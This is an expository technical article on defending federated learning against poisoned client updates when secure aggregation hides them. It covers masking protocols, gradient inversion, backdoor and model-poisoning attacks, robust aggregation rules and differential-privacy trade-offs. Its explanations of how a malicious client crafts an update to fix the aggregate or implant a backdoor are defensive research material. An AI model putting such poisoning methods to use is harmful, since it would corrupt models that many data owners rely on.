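# Defending federated learning against poisoned updates when secure aggregation hides them

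## Federated learning, secure aggregation and poisoned updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*.

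To protect clients' data, many systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. The server therefore cannot inspect an update that a malicious client has crafted to damage or control the model, and any defence against such clients has to work without the server seeing individual updates.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes cross-device learning, in which the clients are phones or other small devices, from cross-silo learning, in which they are organisations. A cross-device system typically draws on a population of a million to ten billion devices and picks 50 to 5,000 of them for each round, and 5% or more of those drop out before the round ends. A cross-silo system has some 2 to 100 clients, which are nearly always reachable. A phone will probably take part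 only once in training a given model, so a server defending against poisoned updates cannot judge it by its past behaviour.

### One training round

A round begins when the server sends the current model, a vector of parameters $w_t$, to a randomly chosen set $S$ of clients. Client $i$ holds $n_i$ training examples. It runs some steps of gradient descent on them, arrives at its own local model $w_{t+1}^i$, and sends back the update $u_i = w_{t+1}^i - w_t$. The server then takes a weighted average of the updates and adds it to the old model:

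$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_{i \in S} \frac{n_i}{N}\, u_i, \qquad N = \sum_{i \in S} n_i .$$

The server chooses the step size $\eta$. With $\eta = 1$, the new model is the weighted average of the local models, a rule that McMahan and colleagues called Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. In FedSGD, the simplest variant, each client computes and sends a single gradient (the direction in which its error grows fastest). Training takes roughly 500 to 10,000 rounds.

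Nothing in the formula requires the server to know any $u_i$ by itself. It needs a weighted sum, and secure aggregation exploits exactly this.

### What a single update gives away

A client computes its update from its data, and the update can reveal much of that data. McMahan and colleagues noted an extreme case in which a model has one input for each word of the vocabulary, so the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. More generally, *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that an observer can reconstruct images and text from an update. The observer starts with a random guess at the data, computes the update that guess would produce, and adjusts the guess until the two updates match.

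For some networks, a server can recover a training example from the gradient with a single division. Suppose the first layer is fully connected, so that neuron $j$ computes $z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$ from the input $x$, and is followed by a ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets the rest to zero. If only one training example activates the neuron, the gradient is $c_j x$ for the weights and $c_j$ for the bias, where $c_j$ is an unknown factor. Dividing the first by the second gives $x$, the training example itself. Larger batches mix many examples in each neuron, which used to limit this approach. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) handles larger batches by repeatedly subtracting recovered examples from the gradient, which leaves some neurons with only one remaining example. A server that observed training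 without interfering recovered 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128. The result covers FedSGD updates and networks with this kind of first layer. For text, *DAGER* (2024) recovers whole batches of up to 128 sequences exactly from the gradients of large language models.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), however, found less risk in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They tried the guess-and-match approach on modern image classifiers and object detectors, with a server that follows the protocol, and judged reconstruction improbable in well-optimised configurations, even when the batch is a single image. They did not test closed-form attacks, attackers with a learned model of what the data look like, or servers that tamper with the model. Their results are compatible with the earlier evidence, since most modern image networks do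 not start with the fully connected layer that the division needs. The risk varies a lot with the architecture, so somebody has to assess it each time. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model of readmission after heart failure; the data-protection authority concluded that the local model weights might expose sensitive information, and the project was not extended. Such assessments are far less critical when individual updates are hidden.

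### Secure aggregation by masking

The standard protocol comes from Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. Every pair of clients $i < j$ agrees on a random mask $s_{ij}$. Client $i$ adds it to its update, client $j$ subtracts it, and each sends the server only the masked result:

$$y_i = u_i + \sum_{j > i} s_{ij} - \sum_{j < i} s_{ji} \pmod R .$$

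In an example with three clients, each update is a single number and $R = 100$, so all arithmetic wraps around at 100. The pairs draw $s_{12} = 37$, $s_{13} = 61$ and $s_{23} = 92$.

| Client | Update | Masks | Value sent (mod 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | + 37 + 61 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | − 37 + 92 | 63 |
| 3 | 4 | − 61 − 92 | 51 |

The server adds 3, 63 and 51 and gets 117, which wraps to 17. This equals 5 + 8 + 4, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. The server learns nothing about client 2 from 63 alone, since a random mask makes every number from 0 to 99 equally likely. In a real system, the clients round their parameters to integers, mask each of the millions of entries this way, and use an $R$ large enough that the true sum never wraps. To save traffic, each pair of clients agrees only on a short random seed, from which both generate the same long mask.

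When a phone drops out, its masks fail to cancel. If client 3 disappears after the masks are in place, the server holds 3 + 63 = 66, while the two remaining updates add up to 13. The extra 53 is $s_{13} + s_{23}$, and the server needs those two masks to remove it.

Secret sharing solves this by splitting a value into pieces held by different parties, so that too few pieces reveal nothing. In Shamir's scheme, the secret is the value at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the curve. To share the secret 5 so that any two parties can recover it, a client picks a random line that crosses the axis at 5, such as $f(x) = 5 + 3x$, and hands out $f(1) = 8$, $f(2) = 11$ and $f(3) = 14$. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret (the real scheme uses modular arithmetic, as above). A polynomial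 of degree $t-1$ raises the threshold from two parties to $t$. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, each client starts by sharing the key used to derive its seeds. If client 3 drops out, the remaining clients send their shares of its key to the server, which rebuilds the key and recomputes 61 and 92.

But suppose client 3 was only slow, and its masked value 51 arrives just after this. The server can now compute 51 + 61 + 92 = 204, which wraps to 4, client 3's update. To prevent this, each client also adds a private mask and shares out its seed. At the end, the remaining clients release, for every client, either the shares that remove its pairwise masks (if it dropped out) or the shares of its private seed (if it delivered its value). An honest client never releases both for the same client.

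How much this guarantees depends on how the server behaves. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) makes the usual distinction between a semi-honest party, which follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees, and a malicious party, which may deviate in any way. A malicious server could collect both kinds of share by telling half the clients that client 3 had dropped out and the other half that it had delivered. A stronger variant of the protocol defends against this by adding a round in which the clients sign the list of survivors. It also uses a public registry of client keys so that the server cannot invent clients. This variant protects privacy but does not restrict the numbers a client submits.

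Secure aggregation adds a modest amount of traffic. With 16-bit entries, about a thousand clients and a million parameters, a client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Computation grows faster, because every client needs a mask with every other. *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) reduces this computation by having each client share masks with only a few neighbours, whose number grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. The semi-honest version of its protocol can serve a billion clients with the same overhead per client as the older protocol had for a thousand. Later designs aim to reduce waiting. In *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024), a contributing client sends a single message whenever it is ready, and in *DisAgg* a small committee of clients computes the sum.

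All of these protocols provide input privacy, meaning that they hide individual updates. The sum and the model trained on it are still revealed, and either may show, for instance, whether a particular record was in the training data. Limiting what the published aggregate reveals requires a separate protection, called output privacy. This is usually provided by differential privacy, which adds enough random noise that one person's or client's data barely change the distribution of what the system releases.

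### One server or several

In the protocols so far, a single server runs everything, and the clients need not trust it with their updates. Other protocols use two or more servers that are assumed not to collude. Each client splits its update into random parts that add up to it and sends one part to each server, so each server receives only random numbers. The three clients from the table might split their updates as 5 = 71 + 34, 8 = 19 + 89 and 4 = 50 + 54, all modulo 100. Server A adds its parts and gets 40, and server B gets 77. Together these give 117, or 17 modulo 100, which is the sum of the three updates.

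Because each server holds part of every update, the servers can keep the updates as long as they like and jointly compute more than a sum. Client dropouts also cause no trouble, since there are no masks left to cancel. But two servers that pool their parts can read every update. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) concede in *RoFL* that this arrangement permits more efficient protocols, but they find its trust assumption hard to realise in practice and treat the single server as the de facto standard. An operator who wants a second server has to find an organisation that is independent, competent and willing to stay online for the whole training run. Clients have to trust that the organisation is independent, because no cryptographic test can establish it.

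### Poisoned updates

Neither arrangement stops a client from sending any vector it chooses. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term model poisoning for attacks in which a client submits a crafted update to damage or control the shared model. Model poisoning gives an attacker more power than data poisoning, in which the attacker changes only the training examples and the ordinary training program still computes the update.

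An untargeted poisoning attack is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor attack makes the model err on inputs the attacker chose but behave normally on others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the examples of an image classifier that labels cars with a racing stripe as birds and a phone keyboard that suggests a particular word to complete certain sentences. The attacker doesn't have to alter the photograph or the sentence when the model is in use. Lycklama and colleagues regard backdoors as the graver threat to the model's integrity, because an operator eventually notices when an untargeted attack stops accuracy from improving, whereas a good backdoor leaves accuracy unchanged. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction but uses "targeted" as the broader term for attacks on a specific task. Either kind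 of attack can be adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence in use.

Plain averaging offers very little resistance to poisoned updates. Suppose 100 clients have equal weights, and 99 honest ones propose changing a parameter by +0.1 while one malicious client wants to change it by −1. If the malicious client sends −1, the average is (9.9 − 1)/100 = 0.089, only slightly below the honest clients' +0.1. If it multiplies its update by 100, the average becomes (9.9 − 100)/100 = −0.901, so one client has determined the direction of the step and almost all of its size. The same arithmetic holds for every other parameter. The attack is even easier late in training, when honest updates are small and partly cancel. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that every fixed weighted sum has this weakness.

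A server that could read the updates would immediately spot a −100 among ninety-nine values of 0.1, but masks hide the individual values. Suppose client 2 in the table above had sent 48 instead of its true value, 8. Its masked value would have been 3 instead of 63, and neither looks unusual. The sum would have been 57 instead of 17. A server that knows what to expect might find that sum odd, but it could not trace the change to client 2. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that secure aggregation makes their attack easier because the server can neither detect an anomalous update nor trace it to its sender.

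### Robust rules for updates that the server can read

If the server can see individual updates, it can combine them with a robust aggregation rule instead of averaging them. Such a rule limits the influence of a malicious minority. Much of the work on these rules predates the concern with hidden updates and comes from distributed computing, where a "Byzantine" participant is one that may behave arbitrarily.

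*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines two of the rules, both of which treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value that the clients propose for each parameter. The trimmed mean removes the largest and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values and averages the rest. Suppose four honest clients propose 4, 5, 6 and 8 for some parameter, and a malicious client proposes 90. The average of all five values is 22.6, while the honest four average 5.75. The median is 6, and the trimmed mean with $\beta = 0.2$ drops 4 and 90 and yields 6.33. If the attacker raises the 90 to 9,000, the median and the trimmed mean stay the same.

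To take the median, the server needs the order of the five values in every coordinate, which it can't work out from their sum. The five values here add up to 113, but so do 22, 22, 23, 23 and 23, whose median is 23.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) works out how much accuracy such rules can preserve. With $m$ clients, $n$ examples per client and a malicious share $\alpha$, the error of training with the trimmed mean is, up to logarithmic factors, of the order

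$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}} .$$

The first term is the error that attackers add. If the share of malicious clients stays the same, this term shrinks with more data per client but not with more clients. The second term is the ordinary statistical error of learning from $nm$ examples, and it shrinks as more clients join. The median's error has a further term of order $1/n$, but the median needs weaker assumptions.

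Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates instead of single parameters. With $m$ clients, of which at most $f$ are malicious, it scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its $m - f - 2$ nearest neighbours and selects the update with the lowest score. It ignores more distant updates because, if all distances counted, two attackers could collude: one could send a distant vector to shift the centre of the updates, and the other could send an update at the shifted centre to be selected. The proof requires $2f + 2 < m$. For the five numbers above, with $f = 1$, each score uses the two nearest neighbours. The scores are 5 for the value 4, 2 for 5, 5 for 6, 13 for 8 and 13,780 for 90, so Krum selects 5. Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates, so the computation grows with the square of the number of clients.

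These three rules rely on honest updates resembling one another. The proof for Krum assumes that all honest clients draw from the same distribution, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected that this is plainly false in federated learning, where people's data differ. *FLTrust* (2020) instead has the server collect a small, clean "root dataset" and train on it each round to produce a reference update. The server then weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches the reference. This does not require a majority of honest clients. It does depend on the root dataset, though, and operators often turn to federated learning because they have no data that look like their clients' data. Like the other three rules, FLTrust also needs information about each client's update, in this case its angle to the reference.

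### Commitments, proofs and joint computation

Running such rules on hidden updates, or replacing them by something cheaper, takes a few cryptographic tools besides secret sharing.

A commitment is a cryptographic value that fixes a hidden number so that its owner cannot change it later. To commit to a number $u$, a client commonly draws a random $r$ and publishes $C = g^{u} h^{r}$, where $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a group in which nobody knows a practical way to compute logarithms. The random $r$ conceals $u$, and the client would have to compute such a logarithm to pass $C$ off as a commitment to another number. The product $g^{u_1}h^{r_1} \cdot g^{u_2}h^{r_2} = g^{u_1+u_2}h^{r_1+r_2}$ is a commitment to $u_1 + u_2$, so a server can multiply the clients' commitments and compare the result with the sum that secure aggregation reveals. The two will not agree if a client has committed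 to one update and masked another. Lycklama and colleagues build RoFL on commitments that combine in this way.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. The most important use here is proving that a committed number lies within a certain range. To prove that a number lies between 0 and 255, a client can commit to eight further values, prove that each is 0 or 1, and let the server check that these bits, weighted by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, add up to the committed number. The weighted bits can add up to at most 255, so a client that has committed to 1,000 cannot complete the proof. The server can therefore run a validity check, a yes-or-no test that an update must pass to be counted, without seeing the update. The most common validity check is a norm bound, which limits the length or the largest entry of an update and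 would have caught the hundredfold scaling in the example above. A norm bound cannot show that a client trained honestly, because a harmful update of ordinary size also passes.

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is joint computation on hidden inputs in which the parties learn only the agreed output. Secure aggregation is the special case where the output is a sum, which is easy to compute, since servers A and B only had to add up their own parts. To multiply two hidden numbers, the servers must exchange messages, and to find out which of two hidden numbers is larger, they need many multiplications. Computing a median consists almost entirely of such comparisons, repeated for every parameter in every round. Lycklama and colleagues consider the overhead of general-purpose MPC among all the clients prohibitive for this reason. MPC protocols also differ in their guarantees, as Zhang and colleagues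 explain. Some are secure only while fewer than half the parties are corrupt. Among those that withstand malicious parties, the weakest detect cheating and abort, so one cheating party can halt a round. The strongest deliver the output to the honest parties whatever the cheating parties do.

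## What hiding the updates costs in robustness

Secure aggregation computes a weighted sum, and a single malicious client can make a weighted sum come out as anything it likes. Blanchard and colleagues prove this in two lines. Let the server combine the updates of $n$ clients by a linear rule

$$F(u_1,\dots,u_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i u_i$$

with fixed, non-zero weights $\lambda_i$. Suppose client $n$ is malicious and wants the result to be the vector $U$. It can send

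$$u_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n}\lambda_i u_i\Big).$$

When the server forms the sum, the honest clients' terms cancel and $F = U$. In the three-client example of the previous section, the updates 5, 8 and 4 add up to 17. To make the sum 50, client 2 sends 50 − (5 + 4) = 41. The wrap-around at 100 does not prevent this, since every target from 0 to 99 has a value that client 2 can send to produce it.

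The proof assumes that the attacker knows the other clients' updates, which secure aggregation hides from clients as well as from the server. Hiding them gives limited protection, because an attacker that knows nothing about them can still send $U/\lambda_n$. The result then differs from $U$ by the honest clients' contribution, which is small late in training.

The server also cannot repair the sum afterwards. The attacker can choose the sum, and can therefore obtain any possible output of whatever function the server applies to it. For example, if the server cuts the sum down to a fixed length, the attacker still controls its direction. Blanchard and colleagues note that the server could set the malicious client's weight, $\lambda_n$, to zero, but only if it knew which client was malicious. A defence therefore has to restrict each update before it enters the sum, or give the server information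 besides the sum.

Under the basic masking protocol, the server cannot switch to another aggregation rule, because the masks cancel only when the masked updates are added. In the example, the masked values were 3, 63 and 51, so their median is 51, while the median of the true updates is 5.

### Three ways to pay for a robust rule

The lemma covers linear rules, so it does not rule out robust aggregation of hidden updates. MPC can compute any function that a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications can express, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. To use these rules on hidden updates, however, designers must accept extra computation, extra trust or extra leakage.

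The heavy computation comes from the nonlinear steps. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) identifies medians and nearest-neighbour searches as the operations that make cryptographic robust aggregation computationally demanding. By a rough count, with 100 clients and a model with a million parameters, servers that find each median by sorting secret-shared updates need at least 525 comparisons per parameter, or more than half a billion comparisons of hidden numbers in every round. Krum needs far fewer comparisons, but it computes a distance for each of 4,950 pairs of clients, and each distance takes a million multiplications.

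Two or three servers can run MPC much faster than 100 phones can, but the clients must trust the servers not to combine their shares of the updates.

Allowing some leakage also reduces the amount of secure computation. The parties can compute an intermediate quantity under encryption or secret sharing, then reveal it so the server can do the rest on ordinary numbers. With Krum, once the server has the 4,950 distances between updates, it can do all the sorting unencrypted.

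### What a defence may reveal

Defences differ a lot in how much they disclose. For the same 100 clients and million parameters, the amounts per round are as follows.

| What the server learns | Amount per round |
|---|---|
| The sum of all updates (plain secure aggregation) | 1 million numbers |
| The sum, and an accept or reject bit for each client | 100 further bits |
| The sum, and the length of each update | 100 further numbers |
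| The sum, and the distance between each pair of updates | 4,950 further numbers |
| A separate sum for each group of ten clients | 10 million numbers |

The amounts are only a rough guide, because a few numbers about one person can matter more than millions about a crowd.

How much an accept or reject bit reveals depends on the test. If the test is a generous norm bound that nearly every honest update passes, an accepted client reveals almost nothing, while a rejected honest client reveals that its data are unusual. If the server could run ten tests on the same update, each halving the range of possible lengths, it would know the update's length to within a thousandth of the starting range. A server that could choose the test freely might test the sign of one particular parameter. Clients therefore need to know the test in advance and answer it only once.

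The check must also happen before the server receives the sum, and the server must receive only one sum per round. Suppose the server first obtains the sum of all three clients' updates, 17, then rejects client 3 and obtains the sum of the other two, 13. It can then subtract 13 from 17 to find client 3's update, 4.

The length of an update measures how much training on the client's data changed the model. A client whose data the model already fits will send a short update, and a sudden long one may mean the client has acquired new data. But the length does not reveal the update's direction, which contains nearly all the information used to reconstruct images or text.

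Pairwise distances reveal much more. They determine the arrangement of the updates up to rotation and reflection, and the sum fixes its centre. The server can see which clients form clusters, presumably because their data are alike, and how far each client's update is from the average. If the server controls some clients and so knows their updates, it can locate the hidden updates relative to those. Several protocols allow this leak in order to run faster.

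A group sum reveals the same kind of information as ordinary secure aggregation, but over fewer clients. Each client contributes a tenth of the total in a group of ten, compared with a hundredth in a group of 100, and the sum for a group of one is simply that client's unprotected update.

### Input privacy and output privacy

Even a perfect MPC protocol gives only input privacy, meaning that it reveals nothing except the agreed output. That output may still reveal a lot about individual clients, and with some robust rules it reveals more than a sum would. Krum, in its basic form, selects one client's update, so a protocol that computes Krum under MPC and publishes the result exposes that client's complete update to gradient inversion. Blanchard and colleagues also discuss repeating the selection to use several updates, which reduces this exposure. The coordinate-wise median has a milder version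 of the problem. With an odd number of clients, each entry is some client's exact value, although the server does not learn whose.

A sum of updates leaks less than the individual updates, but it still leaks information. If every client but one colludes with the server, they can subtract their own updates from the sum to get the remaining client's. Even without collusion, the summed gradients of a word model can show that someone in the round typed a rare word. The trained model also leaks information. Membership inference attacks test whether a given record was in the training data, and Allouah and colleagues note that secret sharing leaves the output open to inference attacks.

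Output privacy usually means differential privacy. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of data that differ in one record, or in everything one client holds. A randomised algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S] + \delta .$$

$\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including or leaving out the record changes no probability by much more than 10%; for $\varepsilon = 1$, it can change a probability by a factor of 2.7. The usual method is to shorten any update longer than some length $C$ to that length, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation proportional to $C/\varepsilon$.

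Noise conflicts with robustness in a different way than masks do, because it destroys information that no protocol can recover. Enough computing power or a better protocol can overcome the obstacles that masks create.

### Who adds the noise

In central differential privacy, clients trust the server with their plain updates, and it adds noise once, to the average. Changing one client moves the average of $n$ updates, each clipped to length at most $C$, by at most $2C/n$, so the noise can be small. In local differential privacy, clients trust nobody and add noise to their own updates before sending them. Each update then needs noise in proportion to $C$, and averaging reduces the noise's standard deviation only by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. With 100 clients, the noise in the average is ten times as large as under central differential privacy, and the squared error is 100 times as large.

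Central differential privacy helps with robustness. Its guarantee that one client's data barely affect the result also applies to a malicious client, as long as the trusted server shortens that client's update like all the others. With $f$ malicious clients, the probability of an outcome can change by a factor of up to $e^{f\varepsilon}$. For ten attackers, that factor is about 2.7 if $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which is still a useful limit, but about 22,000 if $\varepsilon = 1$. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, a 2023 paper discussed below, cites recent results that privacy and robustness are mutually beneficial in this setting.

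Local noise, by contrast, makes poisoned updates harder to distinguish from honest ones because it scatters the honest clients' updates. A malicious client also need not add any noise to its own update.

Early work made the difficulty look worse than it is. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, started from the condition behind the guarantees for Krum and similar rules. If $G$ is the random update of an honest client, the condition is

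$$\kappa^2\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert G - \mathbb{E}G\rVert^2 < \lVert \mathbb{E}G\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the rule and on the numbers of honest and malicious clients. In words, honest updates must scatter by less than a fraction of the length of the true gradient. Noise with variance $s^2$ in each of $d$ parameters adds $d s^2$ to the scatter. Near the end of training the true gradient shrinks to zero while $d s^2$ stays the same, so the condition fails for every rule and every amount of noise.

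The gap can be calculated for their experiments, which used a network of 79,510 parameters and gradients of length at most 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ per step, 60,000 training examples and batches of 50, their formula gives a noise vector of length about 12, six times the longest gradient allowed. With batches of 1,000, the length drops to about 1.7. This fits their results from over 2,000 training runs on small image datasets with 15 clients. Unless the attack was trivially weak, they needed batches of at least 1,000 to match the accuracy that private training reached with batches of about 50 without attackers. In the hardest case, with six attackers and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) stayed below 60% even with batches of 1,500. The same network reached 84–85% without noise or attackers.

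But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. By Blanchard and colleagues' formula, $\kappa$ is about 7.8 for Krum with 15 clients and three attackers, so even at batches of 1,000 the noise is several times the condition's limit. Guerraoui and colleagues still observed reasonable accuracy in such cases. They later added a note to the paper saying that its definition of resilience was restrictive and referring readers to an improved analysis.

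### The lower bound

That analysis is by Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*. They consider $n$ clients with $m$ records each, of which up to $f < n/2$ are malicious, and a semi-honest server. Everything an honest client sends must be $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private with respect to each of its records. The error $\varrho$ is the amount by which the final model's loss on the honest clients' data exceeds the lowest possible loss. For any algorithm that meets these requirements, they prove that in the worst case, up to constants and logarithmic factors, $\varrho$ is at least

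$$\frac{d}{n(\varepsilon m)^2} \;+\; \frac{f}{n(\varepsilon m)^2} \;+\; \frac{fG^2}{n} .$$

The term $d/(n(\varepsilon m)^2)$ comes from privacy alone and remains even if every client is honest. It grows with the number of parameters $d$, because every parameter receives noise, and shrinks with more clients, because averaging reduces that noise.

The last term, $fG^2/n$, is the error due to robustness alone, and no amount of training removes it. $G$ measures how much honest clients' gradients differ from one another.

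The middle term is the extra error from requiring both privacy and robustness. It does not contain $d$, and it shrinks with more records per client but not with more clients if the malicious share $f/n$ stays the same. In outline, the proof places one client's private records among $f$ datasets made up entirely of −1 and $n-f-1$ made up entirely of +1. Because any $f$ clients could be malicious, the algorithm's answer must be close to the average of every group of $n-f$ clients, including groups that contain the private dataset. Anyone who sees the answer can therefore estimate the average of the private records with an error at most about $(n-f)/(f+1)$ times $\varrho$. Differential privacy rules out an estimate with a squared error below the order of $1/(\varepsilon^2m^2)$, so $\varrho$ cannot be smaller than that bound divided by $(n-f)/(f+1)$.

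The middle term, which is the extra error from having both properties, is $f/d$ times the privacy term. With ten attackers and a million parameters, it adds a hundred-thousandth of the error that privacy already causes. So the "trilemma" in the paper's title is real, but with the best possible rule it comes mostly from the large error that local noise adds to protect privacy.

Ordinary robust rules do not do this well. The analysis for the coordinate-wise median gives a middle term $d$ times larger, which makes it $f$ times the privacy term instead of a negligible fraction of it. To match the lower bound, Allouah and colleagues use a rule that measures how far each subset of $n-f$ updates spreads in its most spread-out direction, then averages the subset with the smallest spread. Noise spreads evenly over all directions, so it adds little to the spread in any one of them, whereas the total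 scatter that other rules depend on grows with $d$. The trouble is the number of subsets, which reaches 17 trillion with 100 clients and ten attackers.

The theorem proves the lower bound only for estimating an average, the simplest learning problem, and only when $\varepsilon$ is very small, below about 0.007 for 100 clients with 1,000 records each. The authors say that another proof technique would remove the restriction on $\varepsilon$ but loosen the bound by a logarithmic factor. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), their algorithm achieves the same three terms over a much wider range of $\varepsilon$, again up to a logarithmic factor.

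A more important assumption for hidden updates is that clients do not communicate with one another and that each client's messages are private on their own. The bound therefore does not apply to secure aggregation, in which clients share secrets.

### Sharing secrets instead of trusting the server

Secure aggregation lets clients reach the accuracy of central noise without a trusted server. Each client adds a small share of the noise to its update and then masks the result. That share alone would be too weak to protect the update, but the server sees only the sum, where the shares add up to the full amount. Malicious clients can leave out their shares, so honest clients have to add slightly more. However, the server is again limited to a linear rule, and a malicious client can again send any update unless a validity check stops it.

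CafCor, a method by Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, hides individual updates only partly. Each pair of clients generates cancelling Gaussian noise from a shared secret seed, much as in the masking protocol, and each client also adds some noise of its own. Unlike a mask, this noise is moderate in size, so the server can still run a robust rule on the individual noisy updates.

Each piece of noise must have a variance of the order of $1/(n\varepsilon^2)$. An update carries about $n$ pieces, so its total noise variance is of the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$, the same as under local differential privacy. Averaging the updates cancels the shared pieces and leaves only the clients' own noise, with a variance of the order of $1/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$, as under central differential privacy.

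Malicious clients cause a little noise to remain in the average, because the server has to filter the updates, and the noise that honest clients share with a filtered client no longer cancels. The filter first gives all updates equal weight. It then finds the direction in which they spread most, lowers each update's weight according to how much it contributes to that spread, and repeats. Finally, it returns the weighted average from the round with the least spread. This takes at most $2f$ repetitions, instead of a search through trillions of subsets.

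The table compares the main part of the error, now with privacy for a client's entire dataset. It leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the effect of differing client data. The rows for local and central noise assume no attackers.

| Who adds the noise | What clients must trust | Order of the error | Relative size for $n=100$, $f=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | Nothing | $d/(n\varepsilon^2)$ | 100 |
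| Pairs of clients (CafCor) | Honest clients keep their shared seeds secret | $(f+1)d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 6 |
| The server | The server | $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 1 |

The CafCor row covers the case where all $f$ malicious clients give their seeds to the server. If every client did so, the shared noise would protect nobody and the method would fall back to local privacy. The advantage also shrinks as $f$ grows, and $f$ grows with $n$ when the malicious share is fixed at 10%. The advantage depends on the filter too. With a trimmed mean instead, the guarantee is $fd/(n\varepsilon^2)$, which for these numbers is five times worse than the guarantee for local noise without attackers.

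Experiments tested CafCor with 100 clients on two small image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST. When five attackers kept their seeds from the server, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST, the same as training with a trusted server and no attackers. When the attackers shared their seeds with the server, accuracy on MNIST fell by 8%. Training with purely local noise had difficulty exceeding 30% accuracy, even without attackers.

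The privacy in these experiments was very weak, though. The budgets were $\varepsilon = 26.4$ to 27.8 on MNIST and 39.6 on Fashion-MNIST. At 26.4, the definition allows a client's participation to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of almost 300 billion. Real leakage may well be much smaller than this worst case, but the guarantee offers almost no protection. The budgets were computed numerically, and they exceed the range of the paper's closed-form privacy theorem, which ends at about 9.2 for the chosen $\delta$. The honest clients in this comparison also all drew from the same distribution. The experiments therefore support the ranking in the table, but they provide little evidence on whether CafCor can train a useful model at a budget that would protect clients.

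### Strong privacy and generalization

The lower bound concerns the loss on the training data. The loss on new data is usually what matters, and it also includes the generalization error, the gap between the two. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, published in July, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) asked whether the conflict extends to this gap. They studied local noise combined with the subset-searching rule from the 2023 paper, and found that whether it does depends on how strong the privacy is.

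Privacy and robustness conflict when privacy is weak, meaning that $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$ is sizeable. The generalization error then grows in proportion to the noise, by a factor that includes $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ and is therefore zero when there are no attackers ($f=0$). Once $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$ is no longer sizeable, privacy is strong, and more noise reduces the generalization error, which eventually goes to zero.

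A model generalizes badly if changing a single training record can change it a lot. In the worst case that Boudou and colleagues construct, malicious clients first try to detect whether a particular record is present and then make their updates depend on the answer. More noise lets them deviate further without the aggregation rule excluding them, because honest updates are just as scattered, but it also makes the record harder to detect. While they can still detect it, the extra room to deviate matters more, so adding noise worsens generalization. Once they cannot, differential privacy limits the record's influence. If the loss cannot exceed $\ell_\infty$, changing one record can change the expected loss by at most $\ell_\infty(e^{\varepsilon}-1+\delta)$, which is about a tenth of the maximum loss for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

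Their experiments show the same rise and fall under an adaptive attack that searches in every round for the most damaging deviation the rule will accept. The experiments were small, with seven clients and 200 examples per honest client, because the computation the rule requires grows so quickly. The pattern was clear for logistic regression on synthetic data and MNIST, where the theory applies, and harder to interpret for a neural network on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Individual runs varied widely, so the curves appear only when many runs are averaged.

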